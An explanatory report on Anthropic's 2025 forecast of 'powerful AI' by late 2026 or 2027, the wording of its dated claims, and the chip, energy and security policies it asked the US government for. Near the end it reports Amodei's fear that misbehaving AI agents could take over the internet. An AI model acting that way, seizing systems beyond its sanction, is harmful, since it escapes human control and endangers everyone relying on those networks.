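# Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and the policies it asked for

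## Anthropic, its 2025 submission and what it calls powerful AI

In March 2025 the American company Anthropic told the US government that artificial intelligence (AI) able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields could exist by late 2026 or 2027. In the same ten-page document of policy advice, it asked for tighter export controls on advanced computer chips, government staff and equipment to test AI models, 50 gigawatts of new electric power by 2027, and several smaller measures. It gave the rapid pace of development as its reason for urging the government to treat AI as a critical national asset (Anthropic, 2025).

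Whether Anthropic's policy requests make sense only if its forecast date is right may depend on the request and on how wrong the date is. Powerful AI in 2029 would be a much smaller error than powerful AI in 2045. The forecast itself also needs to be stated carefully, because Anthropic has described "powerful AI" in two ways that differ slightly.

### The company and the White House request

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, program and operate software. The company takes its language about powerful AI from the long public essays of Dario Amodei, its chief executive and co-founder, who has a professional background in biology and neuroscience. In the 2025 submission, Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. It had a commercial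 stake in several of its requests because it sells AI to federal agencies, needs electricity to train its models, and competes with the Chinese developers whom chip controls would hold back.

Anthropic's submission was one of thousands of replies to a public call. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told his advisers to draw up an AI Action Plan, a list of federal actions to keep the United States ahead in AI. Two weeks later, the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could reply by March 15, in at most 15 pages. Officials promised only to consider the replies. They suggested topics including chips, energy, export controls and national security, and encouraged concrete proposals. Anthropic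 volunteered its forecast, as officials had not asked when AI would reach any particular level.

NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The administration released the finished plan on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 policy goals, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*.

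### Two lists of properties

The term "powerful AI" comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described what AI might do for medicine, poor countries and much else within five to ten years of reaching a certain level. He defined that level by listing six properties. Anthropic included four of them, with changes, in its 2025 submission and repeated the same four in the web announcement, a short summary of the submission on its site.

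| Property | Essay, October 2024 | Submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering |
| Computer use | Has every interface that a person working remotely has, and uses it with more skill than the most capable humans | Can navigate every interface that a person doing digital work has |
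| Independence | Carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, and asks for clarification as necessary | Reasons through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and seeks clarification and feedback when needed |
| Physical world | Has no body, but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
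| Copies and speed | Runs as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
| Collaboration | Copies work on separate tasks or together, as people do | Absent |

Amodei's examples of the model's intelligence were proving unsolved mathematical theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. The model could also use a computer to order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, so its lack of a body would limit it less than one might think. He summed up all six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

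The clearest change in the submission is from "smarter than" to "matching or exceeding", so a model that only equals a Nobel laureate in biology would meet the submission's standard but not the essay's. Anthropic also dropped writing from the named fields, along with the mention of novels. And it dropped the condition that the model do everything on a computer with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". That condition was severe because it covered tasks such as video editing, at which few laureates are the best in the world.

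The submission also omits copies and speed, which is a larger difference than any of these. A system with all six of the essay's properties also has the submission's four, but a system could have those four without the other two. Developers could therefore meet the submission's list earlier than the essay's, but not later.

It is hard to say how much earlier. Amodei's own reasoning suggests a small gap, because a laureate-level model would need little further work to run quickly and in millions of copies. He noted that the AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which is 10 to 100 times human speed. Larger models tend to run more slowly and newer chips more quickly, and he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Once the model was trained, its owner could run the copies on the same hardware. He matched the figure of millions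 to the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

But developers have since found that models do better when they use more computation on each problem. Anthropic made this point in July 2025, in a statement on the government's finished plan. If a model needed a long and expensive computation on every question to match a laureate, the same chips would support far fewer than millions of copies, and the model could lose its speed advantage too. Such a system would meet everything on the submission's list but fall well short of a country of geniuses.

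That would matter for policy, because much of the alarm comes from the number of AIs. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. A single AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner, working at human speed, would be very useful to science but would have little effect on the balance of power or the labor market. Anthropic nevertheless kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the submission, directly below a list that no longer included the number of AIs.

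Anthropic most likely shortened a long definition for busy officials. It referred them to Amodei's essay for a fuller treatment, and Amodei repeated all six properties in 2026, so there is little sign that anyone meant to weaken the definition. The short list is still the fair test of the forecast, because Anthropic gave it to the government alongside the date. The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" better fits the longer definition, which includes the copies and the speed.

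Even the fuller picture leaves a good deal open. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to pin it down in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He could not tell whether the forecast referred to the start of a range of capability or to somewhere near its top. Judging the two descriptions close enough to treat as one, he proposed a test based on the work that powerful AI could take over:

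- AI research and development, with virtually no human help and at least about as fast as people would advance it.
- The part of scientific research that people can do remotely, in most relevant fields, for any single company or laboratory.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI systems obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027. His test is much easier to apply than a comparison with a Nobel Prize winner, whose abilities nobody has measured. It is also stricter, since a model could have all four properties on the submission's list and still fail his test, which he inferred partly from the many fast copies that Anthropic left off that list.

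### AGI and transformative AI

Many people would call this AGI (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei called the term imprecise and complained of its "sci-fi baggage and hype"; he was willing to use "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. His standard is also higher than the one many people use for AGI, since the typical person could not win a Nobel Prize.

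Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* objected to the change of name, arguing that only a tiny community associates "AGI" with that baggage, while almost everyone else will hear science fiction in a machine that outthinks Nobel laureates and runs in millions of copies. That seems right about how the phrase sounds. The list of properties is still useful, because an outsider can check whether a model works alone for days much more easily than whether it has "general intelligence".

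Anthropic also writes of "transformative AI", but its 2026 papers use the term in different ways. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May paper on competition with China, uses it to describe what models can do, with the country of geniuses as the level of intelligence the company associates with transformative AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses it to describe what happens to the economy. The paper models how output, wages and unemployment would change up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, the one in which AI has "transformative effects", AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities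 to the scenarios.

Such results depend on more than capability. Korinek and colleagues also had to assume how widely firms use AI, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one. A model might therefore have every property on Anthropic's list and still leave the economy much as before, because most firms had barely begun to use it. Amodei allowed for something like this in 2024, when he pointed out that experiments on cells and animals cannot be rushed and that laws and habits slow the spread of inventions that work well.

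The same ambiguity affects criticism of Anthropic's forecasts. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the ChinAI newsletter's reply to the May 2026 paper, lists seven assumptions as unfounded, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years. Whether that assumption fails could depend on whether one judges it by the models' capabilities or by the growth figures.

### The six groups of requests

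Anthropic divided the 2025 submission into a half on national security and a half on prosperity, with three groups of requests in each. It asked the government to:

- build the expertise, methods and secure computers needed to test any powerful AI model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks;
- tighten export controls on chips, restrict the export of certain models, and do more against smuggling;
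- help AI laboratories protect their models from theft, through shared intelligence and stricter security standards;
- set a target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and speed up permits and transmission lines;
- find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and equip that work with suitable AI;
- collect better data on how AI affects jobs and the economy, and examine what it might do to the tax base.

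Export controls depend partly on laboratory security, because a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who steals a copy has the model without needing the restricted chips to train it. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one leading model could seriously damage the whole system of controls. It asked for classified channels between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies, quicker security clearances for company staff, and technical standards for keeping models encrypted even while they run. It also proposed a study of the extra security that highly autonomous models might need.

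Anthropic wanted the White House budget office to work with Congress on funding and procurement rules for government adoption of AI. It named tax processing, veterans' health care and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration as places to start. It expected the inventory of federal work to be useful in itself because it would expose obstacles inside each agency.

Anthropic predicted that a country of geniuses would "fundamentally transform" the economy, but it asked for fairly little in response. The section is titled "Monitoring the economic impacts of AI and preparing for major actions", but every item in it concerns gathering or studying information, such as adding questions to the Census Bureau's surveys of time use and of businesses, or recording how investment in computing relates to growth. The company had begun similar work that February with its Economic Index, which compares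 how people use Claude with the tasks listed for each occupation in a federal database.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) took up several of these requests that July, including faster permits for data centers and power, wider federal use of AI, federal evaluation of leading models and studies of AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic welcomed most of the plan but wanted rules requiring developers to report on their safety testing. It also objected to the administration's recent reversal on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

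### Compute, chips and gigawatts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. During training, which takes weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Running the finished model, whether as one copy or a million, is called inference. Each answer takes some compute, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

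Compute matters so much because of the scaling laws, which Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document. As developers add compute and training data, models get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill. The original scaling laws are power laws, meaning that each time compute grows by a given factor, the model's error in predicting text falls by about the same fraction. Anthropic's case for an early date relies on this pattern, as does its case for export controls, because if the pattern holds, a country short of chips should end up with weaker models.

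The submission refers to two chips by Nvidia, the American chip designer. The H100 was a standard chip for training advanced models, and Anthropic put the price of 1,700 of them at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each. Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 for sale to China, and in March 2025 US export controls did not cover it. The H20 is worse than the H100 at initially training a model, but it is very good at generating text because of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each word or fragment of a word, so bandwidth often limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does.

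A chip that is good at running models also helps to train them. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many problems by generating text, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic based its argument for controlling the H20 chip on this point. The chip would also be useful for running many copies of a powerful model once one existed.

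All these chips need electricity, so developers describe their largest data centers in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so a gigawatt could supply about 1.4 million of them if it powered nothing else, and considerably fewer once cooling and networking are included. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would require clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Its target of 50 gigawatts would be enough to train ten such models at once, but the same power would also have to run the finished models for users.

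## What Anthropic said about the date, and how firmly

Between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic or Amodei put a date on powerful AI in at least ten essays, statements and interviews. Most of the dates fall between 2026 and 2028, but how firmly Anthropic and Amodei stated them varied a lot. They wrote that powerful AI "could" come by a certain date, that it would "likely" come, that they "expect" it and that it "will be built", sometimes using two of these in one document.

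A timing forecast is really a curve. For every future date it gives the chance that powerful AI exists by then, and that chance can only rise as the date moves later. A sentence about timing picks out one point on the curve, and Anthropic's sentences pick out points of three kinds:

- An earliest date, when the chance stops being negligible and reaches perhaps 10 percent. "Could come as early as" belongs here.
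- A date by which arrival is more likely than not, so the chance is above 50 percent. "Likely" and "we expect" belong here.
- A date by which arrival is nearly certain, at 90 or 95 percent.

One person can hold all three views without contradiction, even though the dates are years apart. But a reader who takes the earliest date as the likely one will misunderstand the forecast.

These claims also differ in how easily events could count against them. If 2027 ends without powerful AI, that would be evidence against "likely by 2027", but "almost certainly by 2030" could still prove correct in the following three years. No outcome would disprove "could come as early as 2026", because it may mean only a 10 percent chance, and events that unlikely usually don't happen.

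### The dated statements

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave only an earliest date for powerful AI. He thought it "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. He wrote that timing could fill a separate essay, and assumed powerful AI would come reasonably soon so he could discuss the five to ten years after it.

Amodei was much firmer within three months. He and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, 2025 that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2027. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) also described more capable AI than Anthropic's later submission did. That AI would finish tasks that take people months or years, such as curing diseases or designing new weapons, while the submission required only hours, days or weeks of independent work.

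Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had been cheap to train, and Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay defending export controls on chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. "Most likely" could mean that the chance of it arriving in those two years is more than half, or only that it is higher than for any other two years. He probably meant the stronger claim, because he went on to describe the geopolitics of 2026 and 2027 as if such AI would exist by then.

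Anthropic was less firm about 2027 in its February 2025 statement on the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies in Paris. It said powerful AI would arrive "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030, without giving a likely date in between. This is probably the most useful of all the statements, because anyone can check the 2030 limit and the word "possibly" shows that the early date shouldn't be relied on.

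The submission and the web announcement, both in the table below, followed in March 2025. The difference between them needs a closer look.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within a few. As in 2024, he said the subject deserved its own essay. He also warned that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined. He was more confident elsewhere in the essay, where, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought the critical period for building the country of geniuses was "very likely" to fall within the several years for which he expected China to lag in making advanced chips.

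Amodei finally gave percentages a few weeks later, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). Patel asked when an AI video editor would be as good as a human editor with six months in the job. Amodei replied that the country of geniuses could do that work. He called its arrival in one to two years, or maybe one to three, "more like a 50/50 thing".

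He put the chance of powerful AI arriving within ten years at 90 percent. He attributed the other ten points to two risks of about five points each. One was upheaval, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories there. The other was that AI might stay weak at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He had almost no such doubt about software, where he expected AI to do the whole job in one or two years.

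These figures are rough. Later in the conversation he put the ten-year chance at 95 or 99 percent. At another point he said he had "very high conviction" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a few years, which sounds like more than even odds.

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028, and that the country of geniuses "may be close at hand". In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two.

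A condition like that lowers the overall odds. If "likely" means 75 percent when the scaling laws hold for long enough, and the chance that they do is 80 percent, the chance of both is 60 percent. If the scaling laws have only a 60 percent chance of holding, the combined chance drops to 45 percent, and arrival by mid-2028 becomes less likely than not unless AI could get there some other way. Amodei did not give a figure for the condition. In January he had written that continued exponential progress was "not certain", though it had a decade of evidence behind it.

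| Date | Document | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | Earliest date |
| January 6, 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger, Wall Street Journal | "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" by 2027 | More likely than not |
| January 2025 | Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | More likely than not, on the natural reading |
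| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | Earliest date |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | Nearly certain |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest date |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Nearly certain, if taken literally |
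| March 2025 | Anthropic, web announcement | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | More likely than not |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Earliest date |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "a very strong chance it comes in the next few" | Between more likely than not and nearly certain |
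| February 2026 | Patel, interview with Amodei | "more like a 50/50 thing" for one to two or three years | On the line for more likely than not |
| February 2026 | Patel, interview with Amodei | "I'm at 90%" for ten years | Nearly certain |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | "in 2028, when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | More likely than not |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely" if scaling laws hold "only a year or two longer" | More likely than not, with a condition |

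The statements do not all describe quite the same AI. Being smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is a lower bar in any single subject than Nobel Prize level, but it covers far more subjects. The Paris statement describes a new state of highly intelligent people, so it seems to require many copies of the AI, which Anthropic left out of the submission's list. These differences could plausibly explain a gap of some months between two dates, but not the change from "likely" in January 2025 to "possibly" in February and back to "we expect" in March.

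### The submission and the web announcement

Anthropic made a stronger forecast in its web announcement than in the submission the announcement was meant to summarize. It wrote in the submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in the announcement it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027".

Every change to the wording makes the forecast firmer or narrower. The summary replaces "could" with "expect" and drops "as soon as", which marked the date as a lower limit. It also adds "early", which shortens the window from 15 months (October 2026 through December 2027) to six (October 2026 through March 2027).

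Anthropic also credited the new wording to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei gave only an earliest date for powerful AI and then set the question of timing aside. His definition of powerful AI mentions 2027, but as the approximate date when computing clusters would be big enough to run millions of copies of a model, which doesn't establish that a powerful enough model would exist by then. Anthropic's submission had correctly cited the essay as a fuller discussion of the technology and its implications. Whoever wrote the announcement seems to have turned that reference into a source for the date.

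Amodei had already published a bolder forecast twice that January, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic made one up for the public. If the announcement had cited the Wall Street Journal article or the DeepSeek essay, "we expect" would have been a fair paraphrase of his views. The narrow window of late 2026 or early 2027 would still have lacked support, unless he and Pottinger used "by 2027" to mean before 2027 began. Most likely, someone who knew what Amodei believed summarized it carelessly and cited the wrong essay.

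The slip still matters for anyone judging the policy requests, because the submission, which the White House had asked for, gives the date less firmly. Officials who read only its ten pages learned that powerful AI might come as soon as late 2026, but had no reason to think that Anthropic considered early 2027 more likely than not.

Anthropic stated flatly in the submission's introduction that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends on January 20, 2029. This is the firmest claim about timing in the document, and it allows almost two years more than the announcement does.

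It is uncertain how much can be inferred from this sentence. It comes a page before Anthropic defines powerful AI, and the company uses "powerful" loosely elsewhere, as when it warns that China can train and run "powerful models" on the H20, a chip already on sale there. If "powerful" meant only that, the claim would be trivial. But an official who reached the definition a page later would naturally apply it to the earlier sentence, and Anthropic should have expected that.

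In its section on testing, Anthropic anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, especially those relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Counted from March 2025, that range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, beginning just as the announcement's window closes. But this forecast concerns large advances in general, which could happen without any model reaching the level of a Nobel laureate.

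Amodei's later odds are hard to reconcile with "will be built during this Administration". Three years from his February 2026 interview with Patel is February 2029, a few weeks after the Administration ends. If his even odds applied to the whole three years, he gave about a 50 percent chance to something his company had told the White House would happen. If they applied to the first two years, the chance by January 2029 would be higher, perhaps 60 or 70 percent. Neither figure would justify an unqualified "will", although his "very high conviction" about the next few years comes closer.

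### A forecast that fits one document and not the other

Some invented numbers make the gap easier to see. Suppose that in March 2025 a forecaster gives powerful AI these chances of existing:

| By | Chance |
|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 15% |
| January 20, 2029 | 60% |
| End of 2030 | 95% |

She could honestly sign the submission's dated forecast. A 15 percent chance is a little less than the chance of rolling a six, and nobody would object to saying that the next roll could be a six. She could also sign the Paris statement, since 95 percent is a reasonable meaning for "almost certainly".

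She could not sign the web announcement, because she thinks the odds are more than five to one against powerful AI by the end of March 2027. If her probability rises evenly between the first two dates in the table, it passes 50 percent in late August 2028, some 17 months after the announcement's window closes. On the same assumption, her probability is about 34 percent by the end of 2027, so she would not have signed the Wall Street Journal article either.

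She would probably hesitate at "will be built during this Administration", because at 60 percent most people would want to write "will probably be built". If she instead puts the chance at 90 percent by January 2029 and 97 percent by the end of 2030, but keeps it at 15 percent by March 2027, she can accept every sentence about timing in the submission, including the "will". Her 50 percent date moves up to early 2028, but she still cannot sign the announcement. Even the strictest reading of the submission does not support the claim that powerful AI was more likely than not by early 2027.

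Under the forecast in the table, there was an 85 percent chance that powerful AI would not exist by the end of March 2027. A reader who believed the announcement might have put that chance at 40 percent. If powerful AI plainly does not exist by then, the miss would be moderate evidence against the announcement, because it was about twice as probable under the table's forecast as under that reader's. It would hardly surprise someone who had relied on the submission. Our forecaster would then put the chance of arrival before the Administration ended at 45 out of the remaining 85 points, or 53 percent.

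Amodei expects no argument over whether powerful AI has arrived. He told Patel that "we would know it" and that everyone in Washington would too. In February 2026 he was clear that it did not yet exist.

### What Amodei made of the firmer version

Most people remember the announcement's wording. Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research has "by early 2027" in its title, and Patel told Amodei that Anthropic had predicted such systems "by late '26 or early '27".

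Amodei did not correct him. He traced the description to *Machines of Loving Grace*, and recalled writing there that "we might get" powerful AI. A moment later he recalled it as "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". The essay is not that definite, and Amodei left out its caveat that there are ways it could take much longer. Anthropic had made the same mistake about the essay in the announcement, which suggests that people at the company had come to remember it as a firmer forecast than it was.

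But he also told Patel that the date was "my hunch" and that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. If the forecast were two years too early, powerful AI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Few readers would infer that much uncertainty from the words "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

Patel tested the forecast against Anthropic's spending. He asked why the company was buying less compute than its rivals if it really expected a country of geniuses so soon. Work of that quality should be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that believed the forecast should want the largest data center it could get.

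Amodei answered that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, so he had to decide early how much compute to buy for 2027. Being wrong about the growth rate by just one year would be enough to bankrupt the company, and so would committing to spend $1 trillion a year if revenue came in at $800 billion.

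He attributed most of this risk to slow adoption by customers. He thought that even if the technology arrived on time, the trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. Large companies have to get new software through legal review, security checks and several layers of management, and a cure for a disease still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

That answer is reasonable, because a company could be quite sure when powerful AI would arrive and still go broke by assuming that customers would pay for it at once. Anthropic's caution therefore doesn't show that Amodei privately doubts the date, or that he has much confidence in it. He was unwilling to risk the company on a forecast he put at about even odds, as you would expect if he meant the word "hunch".

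### Whether the forecast moved

Several of the 2026 statements count from the day of writing, so they must be converted to dates before they can be compared with the earlier ones. One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028. In February 2026, Amodei gave even odds for a period from roughly February 2027 to early 2028 or early 2029. Another year or two of scaling from June 2026 would end between June 2027 and June 2028. In January 2025, Amodei had considered 2026 and 2027 most likely.

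The midpoint of the 2026 to 2027 range in the DeepSeek essay is January 1, 2027, about 23 months after Amodei wrote it. The midpoint of the June 2026 range is December 2027, 18 months after he wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In a little under a year and a half, the midpoint moved about 11 months later, and the remaining wait shrank by only five months. The comparison is approximate because Amodei attached a condition to the June claim and gave no probability in either essay.

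Some slippage is normal, because each month that passes without powerful AI removes a month from the front of the range and moves the midpoint later. But if Amodei had spread all his probability evenly over 2026 and 2027, learning in mid-June 2026 that powerful AI had not yet arrived would have moved his midpoint by less than three months, to late March 2027. Most of the 11 months must come from a change of mind or from loose wording.

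Loose wording may explain much of this. In October 2024, "as early as 2026" meant roughly one to two years away. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away and presented this as what he had written in 2024, although 15 months had passed. In his interview with Patel, he stood by his hunch of "2026, maybe 2027" but also guessed one to three years, a range that begins in February 2027 and overlaps with the first for less than a year. Amodei seems to think of powerful AI as a year or two away and to convert that into dates when someone asks.

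A forecast that is always a year or two away is a warning sign, and a fixed date is the best protection against it. In 2025 Anthropic gave two fixed dates, January 2029 in the submission and the end of 2030 in the Paris statement. Those are the best dates to use for holding the company to its word.

The Paris date may have weakened a little. If Amodei put the chance of arrival by early 2036 at 90 percent, his chance for 2030 could not have been higher, and 90 percent is a little low for "almost certainly". But Patel had framed the question around ten years, and Amodei used the figure to show how little doubt he had over that period, so it would be a mistake to read it as a new outer limit.

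The May 2026 paper is harder to interpret, because its choice of 2028 fits an arrival in 2027 at least as well as a later one. Someone who still expected powerful AI in early 2027 could truthfully write that it would have arrived by 2028. Anthropic also had a reason to choose a later year for its scenarios. In the more hopeful one, the country of geniuses is already a reality across industries such as finance and health care, and industries need time to adopt a technology after it appears.

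By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed than about delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Such a swarm would need great skill at hacking but no particular talent for biology, so the same date does not apply to powerful AI, though it suggests that he did not expect a long wait.

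In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which supports the same reading. In 2024 he had counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. If he still counted that way, powerful AI was about to arrive or had already arrived. But he may have been writing loosely, as he had about dates before. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", which describes progress so far and sets no deadline for the rest.

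His new proposal also makes the old forecast harder to judge. He now wants developers to slow down, and he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If they do and powerful AI arrives in 2029, the forecast might have been wrong, or it might have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

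## The argument for an early date, and how it stands in December 2026

Amodei has given his reasons for expecting powerful AI soon mostly in passing, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and *The Adolescence of Technology*. They amount to four premises:

1. Models get better at nearly every mental task, and smoothly, as developers train them with more compute.
2. New methods get more out of the same compute each year, and reinforcement learning has opened a second route to improvement.
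3. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, so progress feeds on itself.
4. All this continues for a few more years.

Amodei concluded in January 2026 that if the trend in AI progress continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He openly called only that premise uncertain, though he had also described his figure for the yearly gain from new methods as a guess.

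### Compute and better methods

Amodei illustrated smooth improvement with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If each tenfold increase in cost kept adding 20 points, a $10 billion model would solve them all. He thought another tenfold increase might be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student, and that AI smarter than almost all humans would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

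A smooth trend in test scores doesn't show how far the test is from the goal. On SWE-bench, a standard programming test, models try to fix real reported bugs in real programs. Their scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, yet Anthropic still needs its engineers. Nobody knows which score on which test would correspond to the ability of a Nobel laureate. Money is also a limit, since two more tenfold increases would take spending from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

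Developers can also get better models without spending more. If an improvement halves the compute needed for a given result, Amodei calls it a 2x "compute multiplier". He wrote that every leading company finds multipliers of about 1.2x regularly, 2x sometimes, and 10x very occasionally. In 2020, his team estimated that such gains in algorithms came to 1.68x a year. By January 2025, he guessed the rate was about 4x, including gains from better hardware and from running models more efficiently.

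If the cost of reaching a given result fell by a factor of 4 each year, a result that cost $1 billion in January 2025 would cost about $63 million two years later. If it fell by a factor of 1.68 each year, the same result would cost about $354 million. Developers spend the savings on training a smarter model because one is worth so much.

This premise has held up well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. But learning to reach a known level of capability with less compute doesn't guarantee reaching a new one, and a steady average rate of yearly progress can hide a dependence on rare, large ideas.

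Amodei also expected fast progress because of reinforcement learning. In early 2025 developers were spending so little on this stage of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and they were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, which developers could make quickly because their budgets for ordinary training were already far larger.

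They can do that only once. Amodei called the moment a "crossover point" and expected the easy gains to end as everyone moved up the curve. He also wrote that the method worked best on select tasks with objectively measurable results, such as mathematics and coding competitions, a restriction that mattered a great deal in 2026.

### AI that builds AI

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, and that one generation of AI might build the next on its own in as little as one to two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, later reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It also cited a March poll of 130 research staff, in which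 the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Favaro and Clark thought that eight almost certainly overstated the productivity gain and that the true figure in March was somewhat below four. Ryan Greenblatt thought it was far below four. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that Anthropic had not explained what "4x" meant. By his proposed definition, AI makes a company four times as productive if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee do everything four times as fast without it. His own low-confidence guess for Anthropic was 1.55.

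He then worked out how much such a speedup would matter. Research needs experiments as well as people, so he assumed that algorithmic progress grows with labor speed raised to the power 0.55 when the compute for experiments stays fixed. He also assumed that two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge:

overall speed of progress = ⅔ × (labor speed)^0.55 + ⅓

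A labor speed of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a labor speed of 1.55 makes it about 1.18 times as fast. Two years of ordinary progress would take less than 14 months at the higher figure and about 20 months at the lower one. The smaller speedup would help a developer, but it would not make up for a forecast that was several years too early. The exponent is also a guess. Greenblatt found anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold labor speedup would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

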